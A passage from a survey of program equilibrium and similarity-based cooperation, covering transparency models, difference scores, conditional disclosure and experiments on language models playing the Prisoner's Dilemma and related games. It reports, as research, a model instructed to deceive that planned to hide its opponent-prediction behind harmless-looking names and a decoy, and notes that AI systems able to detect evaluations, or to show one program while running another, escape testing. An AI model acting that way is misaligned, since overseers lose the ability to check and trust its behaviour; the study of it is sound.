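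The results also depend slightly on the open question about proof lengths described earlier, which affects two matches involving bounded FairBot in the original set of eight. In their main analysis, Duclaux and colleagues assume that bounded FairBot can't find the proofs it needs in these matches. If it can, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

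None of these sets includes CliqueBot. Adding it would make the outcome depend more on the starting population. In a population of two differently worded CliqueBots, each gets 2 when it meets its own copy and 0 otherwise, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. The same happens in the scheduling example if the only programs are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and each player is equally likely to be Row or Column. Each program then averages 2 against its own copy and 0 against the other, so the population settles on the slot that more players chose at the start.

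## When players know each other's procedures only in part

CliqueBot, FairBot and the simulating programs know their opponents' procedures exactly, because they can read or run the code. Players often know less, and may know only, for example, that their programs came from the same developer. Such partial knowledge can support cooperation only if what one player sees would change with the other's behaviour.

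### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each possible program, instead of the opponent's code. A "transparency map" sets this belief according to the program the opponent submits. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it carries no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

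A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Bounded FairBot becomes the following program, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures its caution.

```
Cautious FairBot(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program X with positive probability in the belief:
        if there is a short enough proof that X cooperates
           when X is certain that it faces Cautious FairBot:
            total = total + the probability of X
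    if total ≥ α:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.6 to the opponent being a copy of this program and 0.4 to it being a program that always defects. If the copy provably cooperates, the program cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.8. Unlike the original, the program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may always defect.

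### Deviations that the other player can't detect

Row has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations if she can change what her program does without changing the information Column's program receives about it. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that takes that action on that belief and gives Column's program the same information. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the base game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

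1. Suppose the two programs are in equilibrium, with Row's playing a and Column's playing b.
2. Let x be Row's best response to b in the base game.
3. Row can submit a program that plays x and looks the same to Column's program as her original one.
4. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b.
5. Row can't gain from this switch, because the programs were in equilibrium. So a was already a best response to b.
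6. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, every such Nash equilibrium of the base game is also an equilibrium under any transparency map, as in an ordinary program game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome left, even if only one player has undetectable deviations. If Row has them, her program defects in equilibrium by step 5, so Column does best by defecting too. In the Ultimatum Game, the theorem doesn't exclude any whole-dollar division of the money, since each is already the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

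The players may still learn a good deal about each other. For example, Column might learn which company wrote Row's program, but this doesn't help him if the same company also offers a program that defects.

### How cooperation rises with transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also tested intermediate cases, using the eight programs from their study of populations and the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the average share of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, a player starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A transparency of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much as if three equally likely programs remained.

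They used two kinds of belief. A behavioural belief gives more probability to programs that act like the actual opponent, and a syntactic belief gives more to programs whose code is structured like the opponent's. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
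| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The same happened at every higher level, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium.

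Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, with three exceptions. All three involved behavioural beliefs at low transparency, such as levels from 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution of 0.9. There the populations kept cycling among four programs, and about 20% of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

These results assume that bounded FairBot can't find certain proofs, but whether it can depends on the open question about proof lengths. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, then disappear as transparency rises. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency preserves existing equilibria in general, since changing every program's input may change how the programs act.

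The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Whenever transparency was above zero, a program's belief gave its actual opponent a higher probability than any other candidate. A program that picked the most likely candidate would therefore have identified its opponent every time. None of the eight did this, so the thresholds measure how much evidence these cautious programs require, which may be far more than is necessary for cooperation.

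### Seeing only a difference score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only one number, a score for how different the two programs are. In the simplest example, each designer chooses a threshold, and the program cooperates if the score is no higher than that threshold. The score is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

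If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the difference is zero, the scores never exceed 1, and both programs cooperate. If Row lowers her threshold to 1 − x, the difference becomes x.

- Her own program cooperates if x plus the error is at most 1 − x. For x up to one half, this has probability 1 − 2x.
- Column's program cooperates if x plus the error is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x.

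If Row lowers her threshold, she gains 2x by cooperating less often. She also loses 2x, because Column cooperates less often and his cooperation is worth 2 to her each time. She therefore breaks even, but she loses if she lowers her threshold by more than one half. Raising it doesn't help either, because her program would still always cooperate and Column's would do so less often. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, though not a strict one. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and defecting against a cooperator were worth 4, Row would lose by lowering her threshold at all.

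Any other threshold between 0 and 1 also gives an equilibrium if both designers choose it. At 0.5, for example, each program cooperates half the time. It is also an equilibrium for both designers to always defect.

Larger errors don't make cooperation harder in this model, because the designers can choose higher thresholds, such as 10 if the errors range up to 10. The shape of the error distribution matters more. If the errors follow a bell curve, no equilibrium of the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a threshold above the most common error, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

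#### Which outcomes a score can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every outcome Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows two players, some way of computing the score makes that outcome an equilibrium outcome here too. In the equilibrium they construct, each designer submits a program that plays its part of the target outcome if the score is below one half and otherwise punishes the opponent. The score is 0 if the designers submit exactly these two programs and 1 otherwise.

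This score has the same role as CliqueBot's comparison of texts, so whoever defines it largely determines what the players can achieve. It can support very unequal outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player might always cooperate and get 4/3, while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 7/3.

Scores that measure similarity more naturally support fewer outcomes. Suppose the score treats both players alike and is lowest for exact copies, and a program can play any strategy while still looking as different as possible from its opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric game with additively separable payoffs, both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Roughly, a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out the unequal outcome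 above.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Ultimatum Game, where the players have different roles. It can also fail in symmetric games without separable payoffs. In one example, players who cooperate also play Chicken for an extra payoff. Similarity leads them to cooperate but doesn't determine who swerves.

#### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to use such a score. In their harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network had to reproduce one complicated mathematical function to cooperate and another to defect, with partial cooperation in between. Each network received −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns learning a best response to each other.

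When the networks started from random settings, the 26 runs generally ended in mutual defection. A network has a reason to cooperate with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and neither network was likely to find this rule by chance.

The researchers then added a first stage, in which they trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two networks' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. Cooperative equilibria were therefore stable enough for the networks to stay near them, but the networks needed the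 first stage to find them.

### Similarity as the chance of deviating together

Difference scores work for designers who follow causal decision theory, because changing a program changes the score the opponent's program receives. Similarity can also matter to players who choose an action directly, if they treat their own choices as evidence of what a similar player will choose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for such players, developed to describe how language models reason about similarity.

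Let b be the probability, in a player's view, that the other player would deviate in the same way if she did. Otherwise, the other player keeps to the original strategy. In a symmetric two-player game, let u(s, t) be the payoff from playing s against t. A strategy s that both players follow is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2b. This is no more than the 2 from continuing to cooperate if b is at least 1/2. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2b. This is no more than the 1 from continuing to defect if b is at most 1/2.

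| Value of b | Similarity equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both defect |
| Exactly 1/2 | Both cooperate with any shared probability |
| Above 1/2 | Both cooperate |

This agrees with the near-copy calculation under EDT. With payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation and 11 for defecting against a cooperator, b only needs to be 1/10.

At b = 0, the other player never joins in a deviation, so the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. At b = 1, the other player always joins in, so the players must choose the best strategy that both could follow, as exact copies would under EDT.

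In many games, behavior changes gradually between these limits. In Chicken with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the definition implies that each driver swerves with probability (1 + 3b)/(2 + 2b). This probability rises from 1/2 at b = 0 to 5/6 at b = 1/2, and reaches 1 only for exact copies. When b is below 1, going straight with a small probability is worthwhile because the other driver may still swerve.

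Kundu and colleagues prove that near-copies do almost as well as copies. With two players, a similarity equilibrium gives each player at least the best payoff available from a shared strategy, minus (1 − b) times the gap between that player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game, where b measures how similar the players are. With n equally similar players, bⁿ⁻¹ replaces b, because all the others must deviate together. If b is 0.9 and there are eleven players, bⁿ⁻¹ is about 0.35, so the guarantee is much weaker.

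Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives each player 1, a win gives 2 and a loss gives −2. With b below 1, a player expects to gain by switching from any shared choice to the one that beats it. Randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either, because a player who deviates to a single choice makes ties more likely.

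Kundu and colleagues accept that the concept assumes some form of evidential reasoning, so it doesn't describe players who follow CDT. The definition also takes b as given. Two programs may answer 95% of exam questions alike because both know the right answers, and that agreement is little evidence that one would defect if the other did. Kundu and colleagues point out that a similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will act in the game.

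### Visible code and private information

Players may also be able to read each other's programs without knowing each other's payoffs or strengths. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong.

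Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 10 and fighting costs each country 1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. It expects 1 from war if weak and 5 if strong, and accepts any offer at least that high. If Country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that Country 2 is weak, its best offer is 1. Country 1 then gets 9 if Country 2 is weak and 3 if Country 2 is strong and fights, an average of 7.8. An offer of 5 would leave it with only 5. So a strong Country 2 goes to war, although both countries would prefer a deal.

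A strong Country 2 keeps inspectors out, even though they could prove its strength, because they would also discover a weak point in its defences that Country 1 could then attack. Country 1 wouldn't attack without knowing the location, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If Country 2 admitted the inspectors, it would get an offer of 5 and then suffer the attack. In many other situations, players disclose everything voluntarily because others interpret silence as a bad sign, but that isn't enough to make Country 2 disclose here.

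Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offering 5.5 to a strong opponent and not exploiting the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 5.5 instead of 5, and Country 1 gets 4.5 instead of 3. A weak Country 2 still gets 1.

#### How the mechanism works

In the general model, each player learns their own private information and then submits a commitment device. The device determines the player's action and which other players receive that information, depending on the devices the others submitted.

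1. The players agree on a set of devices and a target, which says what they will do for every combination of private information.
2. If everyone submits the agreed devices, the devices disclose everything to each other and play the target.
3. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves but keep it from the deviator, and punish that player.

Each device checks only the identity of the other devices, not whether they disclose anything, so the decisions aren't circular. The deviator must stay uninformed because the punishment may work only if that player doesn't know what the others know.

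DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions. The players could reach them with full information, and each player gets at least what they could expect if they deviated and received the worst punishment, given their own private information but not the others'.

The theorem requires that players can prove what they disclose. They may stay silent, but they can't lie. They must also start with the same probabilities for everyone's private information and have access to a shared source of random numbers.

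Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can't prove their private information. Her equilibria must therefore give nobody a reason to lie. The agreement between the two countries would fail this test, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and get 5.5 instead of 1. The contracts that Peters and Szentes studied can disclose private information but still support fewer outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this is because those contracts disclose it to everyone, including a deviator, who can then exploit it.

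The agreed devices recognise only each other, as CliqueBots do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program based on ε-grounded FairBot. For this program, cooperating means disclosing its information and playing its part of the target. It usually simulates the other programs to check that they do the same, but with a small probability it cooperates without finishing these checks. Shared random numbers make all the copies do this together, so the simulations end.

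A player can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by deviating from this program, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 10 and ε is 0.01, the most a player can gain is about 0.2. The program also occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated, because it sometimes has to cut a simulation short.

### Faked signals and substituted code

A player who sees only a signal has to consider whether the other player can fake it. Suppose a program that defects can pass for a copy of its opponent with probability f, and the opponent cooperates only with copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gets 3 if the disguise works and 1 if it fails, for an average of 1 + 2f. This exceeds the 2 from mutual cooperation if f is above one half. If mutual cooperation gave each player 10 and defecting against a cooperator gave 11, with mutual defection still giving 1, the disguise would have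 to work more than 90% of the time for the defector to do better.

Oesterheld and colleagues include a model of this kind, in which each player tries to set the difference score to zero and sometimes succeeds. Ordinary errors in the score affect honest and dishonest programs alike, and the designers can adjust their thresholds to allow for them. Successfully faking a zero makes cooperation harder because it hides the deviations that the score should reveal.

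Testing a program has a similar weakness. If Column can see only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can change how the program behaves on every other input without Column noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such changes only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. They note that the same problem arises with AI systems that can detect an evaluation.

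Reading an opponent's source code doesn't help if the opponent runs something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the practical obstacles to their scheme, since players have to show that the code they share governs their behaviour. A designer who can display one program and run another can deviate without being detected, however carefully the opponent reads the displayed code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such designer is enough to make mutual defection the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

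Sharing the real code creates another problem when players have private information, because an opponent may be able to read it in the code without disclosing anything in return. Players could avoid this by keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and sharing only the strategy module. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures that their commitment devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The players wouldn't need a mediator to make decisions for them, but they would have to trust the box and verify that each copy inside matched the agent outside.

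## What language models do when they can read or recognise each other

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write programs and reason in words about a player that resembles them. Researchers have therefore begun using them to test some of the theories described so far.

### How models play without such knowledge

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which selfish play hurts everyone, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In one-shot play, the modern models always defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned step by step. Under both CDT and EDT, a player should defect if she has no reason to think the other player's choice will match hers. So if a model cooperates after learning something about the other player, that information is a plausible cause.

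Repeated games provide a less clean baseline, because models that meet repeatedly can cooperate a great deal without knowing anything about each other's procedures. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games over several rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody could punish a defection any more, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

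### Reading and writing code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict what a program will do. A model read each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version, the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless text so that a model couldn't recognise a famous strategy by its name.

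The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs in their original form and 84% of those with meaningless names. Much stronger models have appeared since. The opponent in this test never reads code, so the models didn't face the circular case in which each program's behaviour depends on the other's.

#### Models that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In every stage, each copy wrote a program, and the programs played a ten-round game in which each could read the other's code. Each copy saw its opponent's last program before writing its next one. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a small grid, and a player who takes a coin of the opponent's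 colour gains 1 point while the opponent loses 2.

The researchers gave each copy one of three goals: to maximise its score, to maximise it while cooperating as much as possible, or to maximise it using deception where that would help. Whatever their goal, players generally scored best against a cooperative opponent. The other two types exploited cooperative players only moderately, and deceptive players didn't score much more than their opponents.

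One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. The player planned to hide the prediction with harmless-looking function names and a decoy function. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but had no decoy function.

Reading code during play explains little of the cooperation in these matches. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time, and many settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds only to earlier moves. The models mostly used their opponents' code between stages, when they rewrote their own programs. GPT-4o, as a judge, classified only about 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

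Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics, the population model described earlier, to see which goals would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the starting population determined whether cooperative or deceptive players took over. In the Coin Game, players who simply maximised their score always took over. The prompt may matter as much as the game. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better.

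Results also depended on the game in one of the few earlier experiments, which Adrian Hutter ran in 2020 with simple learning programs that could predict each other's responses. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the experiment as showing that such learners don't converge on cooperation, but Hutter reports more mixed results. Learners that also anticipated how their opponent would learn reliably cooperated in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken they often failed to settle who would give way.

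#### Recognising similar programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether a language model could write something less fragile than CliqueBot by asking DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar code, not just identical code. In each of ten runs, the model wrote the two players' programs separately. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation.

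Two differently worded CliqueBots would have defected in every round. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison of code was inconclusive. Two programs that follow this advice can cooperate without recognising any similarity.

### Strategies written in plain language

In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, published in August 2026, strategies are short texts rather than code, and all players can read them. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. The recipient can't refuse, unlike the Responder in the Ultimatum Game, but every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

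Each extra unit of money is worth less to a player than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by only 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. The table shows the top three and bottom two of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperative strategies, but not with those that share unconditionally | 59.01 |
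| Chivalry | Treats the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.43 |

Each of the six strategies below the top three was weakly dominated by another strategy in the pool. This fits the prediction that conditional cooperators do well when players can read each other's strategies.

Mirror is essentially FairBot written in words, and it raises the same problem when it meets its own copy, because mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy its rule. For FairBot, Löb's theorem shows that the two copies cooperate. For Mirror, the judging model chose sharing. In one decision, its recorded reasoning was that Mirror is cooperative in nature and that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate with each other.

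Glass had two other models judge all 81 pairings again. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The results therefore don't depend on one company's model. But all three models presumably learned from many of the same texts about tit for tat, so their agreement doesn't show that Mirror's rule logically requires sharing.

Two conditional cooperators can also fail to cooperate with each other because they treat a third player differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous also shares with selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition take from each other.

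With only nine strategies, small changes to the pool can change the ranking. Mirror beat Cooperation coalition by 0.05, and would have lost without Chivalry, which punished the coalition. Glass wrote short, honest descriptions, so the tournament doesn't test texts designed to mislead the judge. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a player valued each unit of money equally, sharing would only move money from one player to the other. If sharing were worth even less, selfish players would take over in Glass's population model.

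### Telling models how similar they are

The theory of similar players makes more precise predictions. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, causal decision theory (CDT) always recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating if the other player is more likely to be a copy than to be an unrelated stranger.

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested these predictions on nine models. In the prompt, they asked each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other player's way of reaching decisions was to its own, as a percentage. They tried every multiple of ten from 0% to 100% and collected ten answers for each. With so few answers, the cooperation rates can easily be off by 15 percentage points where a model's answers varied.

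| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rises from never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
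| GPT-4o | Chooses largely at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, a little above the 50% threshold. But the right threshold depends on what "80% similar" means. In many of their written calculations, the models treated the score as the probability of being copied and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, which gives a threshold of 50%. In others, they assumed that a player who didn't copy them would do the opposite, which gives 75%, as in the near-copy example. Claude Haiku once calculated payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting at 80% similarity, the same as in that example.

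The models used little reasoning in the main experiment. When Kundu and colleagues had Gemini reason for longer, it defected below 50% and cooperated above it, in line with the first calculation.

#### Changing the payoffs

Changing the payoffs provides a stronger test. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 shouldn't affect the decision, and it made no qualitative difference. Raising the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, while keeping the gain from defecting at 1, should lower the threshold for cooperating to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did start to cooperate at much lower scores, and they almost always cooperated once the score reached 10–30%. A general tendency to be nice to similar players wouldn't by itself explain why the switch to cooperation moved to roughly the predicted threshold.

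The models' written reasoning also suggests self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every similarity score. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' total payoff was rare. Written reasoning doesn't fully record how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the effect of changing the payoffs.

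#### Models that defect against a perfect match

GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. Its reasoning was that defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a player who reasons the same way will also defect. Claude Haiku's reasoning was sometimes the same at high similarity scores. As Spohn pointed out about Hofstadter's reasoning, the premise that both players will reach the same conclusion doesn't determine which conclusion they will reach. This may also explain why Claude Haiku's cooperation collapsed when similarity was nearly perfect, since a higher score supports the argument for defecting as much as the argument for cooperating.

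#### Other games

The models followed the theory less closely in other games. In a three-player game, each player could contribute one unit to a common fund, which grew by half before the players split it evenly. Similarity above 50% should again be enough for cooperation. Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

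The benefits in this game add up, so one matching player is worth half as much as two. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other two players matches with probability 50%, both match only 25% of the time, but that low chance is no reason to hold back.

Under the theory, drivers in Chicken who are not exact copies should sometimes go straight. Most of the models swerved every time when given any similarity score, but Gemma always went straight at 0% similarity. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver wouldn't make the same choice, but two drivers who both reason this way will crash.

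### Meaningless and misleading scores

Kundu and colleagues also told the models where a score came from, to test whether they checked that it was relevant to the game. The sources included exam questions, moral dilemmas, personality tests, and random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls.

The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to high scores even when these measured only the similarity of random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma generally identified such scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt listed the similarity score as unavailable.

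EDT doesn't justify any of this, because random sequences carry no information about the other player's choice. The models may have treated the mention of similarity as a hint about how to play. Similarly, people in a 2004 experiment were more willing to help a stranger who supposedly shared their birthday.

#### Scores from real comparisons

The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs drawn from five models and had the models play each other. When the score measured agreement on moral questions or personality tests, players averaged about 1.7 points (full cooperation would have given 2 and full defection 1). When it measured agreement on a very hard exam, they averaged 1.02, because the models' answers differed so much that the scores gave little reason to cooperate. When it measured agreement on Newcomb-like problems, which are much closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than personality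 tests are, they averaged 1.43.

Models can also estimate similarity themselves. When they read each other's exam answers and explanations, they judged themselves much more similar than the answers alone suggested, and the average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62. This kind of cooperation is easy to exploit. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, so a model that cooperates with it because they seem similar gets 0 while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3.

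#### Contracts, mediators and repetition

Tewolde and colleagues compared four other ways to make cooperation worthwhile.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see what a new partner did before.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. The mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
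- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay 2 points to a cooperator, for example, cooperating becomes the dominant strategy.

Contracts and mediation were the most effective. The mediator in the example gives two players who delegate to it the same protection as a pair of CliqueBots, without requiring them to read any code. Repetition was much less effective when players kept changing partners. When Tewolde and colleagues let models with higher payoffs become more common, cooperation under these arrangements increased.

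In Kundu and colleagues' ranking, scores based on agreement about moral questions or personality tests came second, behind contracts and just ahead of mediation. Scores the models estimated themselves ranked from fourth to level with contracts, depending on the test and on whether the models saw each other's answers, explanations or both. This comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models. Contracts and mediators give even players who follow CDT a reason to cooperate, whereas similarity scores work only on models that treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's choice.

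### Playing against copies

Researchers can tell models that the other player is the same model, instead of giving them a score. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with thirteen models in one-shot games where the copies couldn't communicate. It scored each result on a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and −1 is the worst outcome in the payoff table.

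Two large commercial models did well in the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the eleven smaller models, whose weights are public, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Models can sometimes score high without reasoning about copies. In some of the games, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and ordinary players could reach it because it stands out. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test, since its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Even there, a middling score is hard to interpret. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two players who toss coins average 1.5 each, for a score of 0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues also report no otherwise identical trials in which the models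 didn't know they faced copies.

#### Games that require different choices

Copies should find it harder when they need to choose different actions. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, such as the earlier two-door game. Identical players can avoid most of this loss by randomising, but these models picked the same action much more often than they would have by chance. Some also did badly in a game where both players want to match but each prefers a different outcome. The two commercial models didn't have this problem.

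Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any difference between the copies. But they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would solve the problem if both copies followed it. Better models may have used such a rule, though the study doesn't establish this.

Cooperation was much harder in groups. The eleven smaller models also played games between two teams of two or three copies each. When there were two possible actions, some models scored well above zero in several types of game. When there were three, nearly all scores were negative, and the only clearly positive ones came from two models in games where each team has to reach a target. The researchers left out the commercial models because of cost.

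#### Identity or correlation

A model might cooperate with its copy because it expects their choices to match, as EDT and LDT recommend, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, varying whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. When the other player's choices would match theirs, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. This supports the first explanation, in which identity matters only as evidence of how the other player will act.

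In these experiments, the prompt stated how similar the players were, but in practice a player would often have to infer this. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies models that infer it from records of earlier interactions. This is closer to the embedded agents described earlier, who gradually became convinced that they faced a copy because their moves kept matching. A record of play also gives a model evidence it can check, unlike a stated similarity score.

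### The effects of wording and training

Some results change when the wording changes but the information doesn't, which no decision theory justifies. When Kundu and colleagues described players as, say, 20% different instead of 80% similar, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma now cooperated only with players who were 0% different. Gemini behaved much as before.

The researchers had also revised their prompt several times. In the first version, they told the models only that the players were similar to some degree. Models interpreted this in at least three ways, including as having similar values and as giving correlated answers. In the final version, the researchers specified that the players reason towards decisions in similar ways, and introduced this as a "twist". This made the question clearer but also gave the models a strong hint that similarity should affect their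 choice.

Other experiments give further reasons for caution.

- *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the language of the prompt and on the size of the payoffs, even when their proportions stayed the same. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative.
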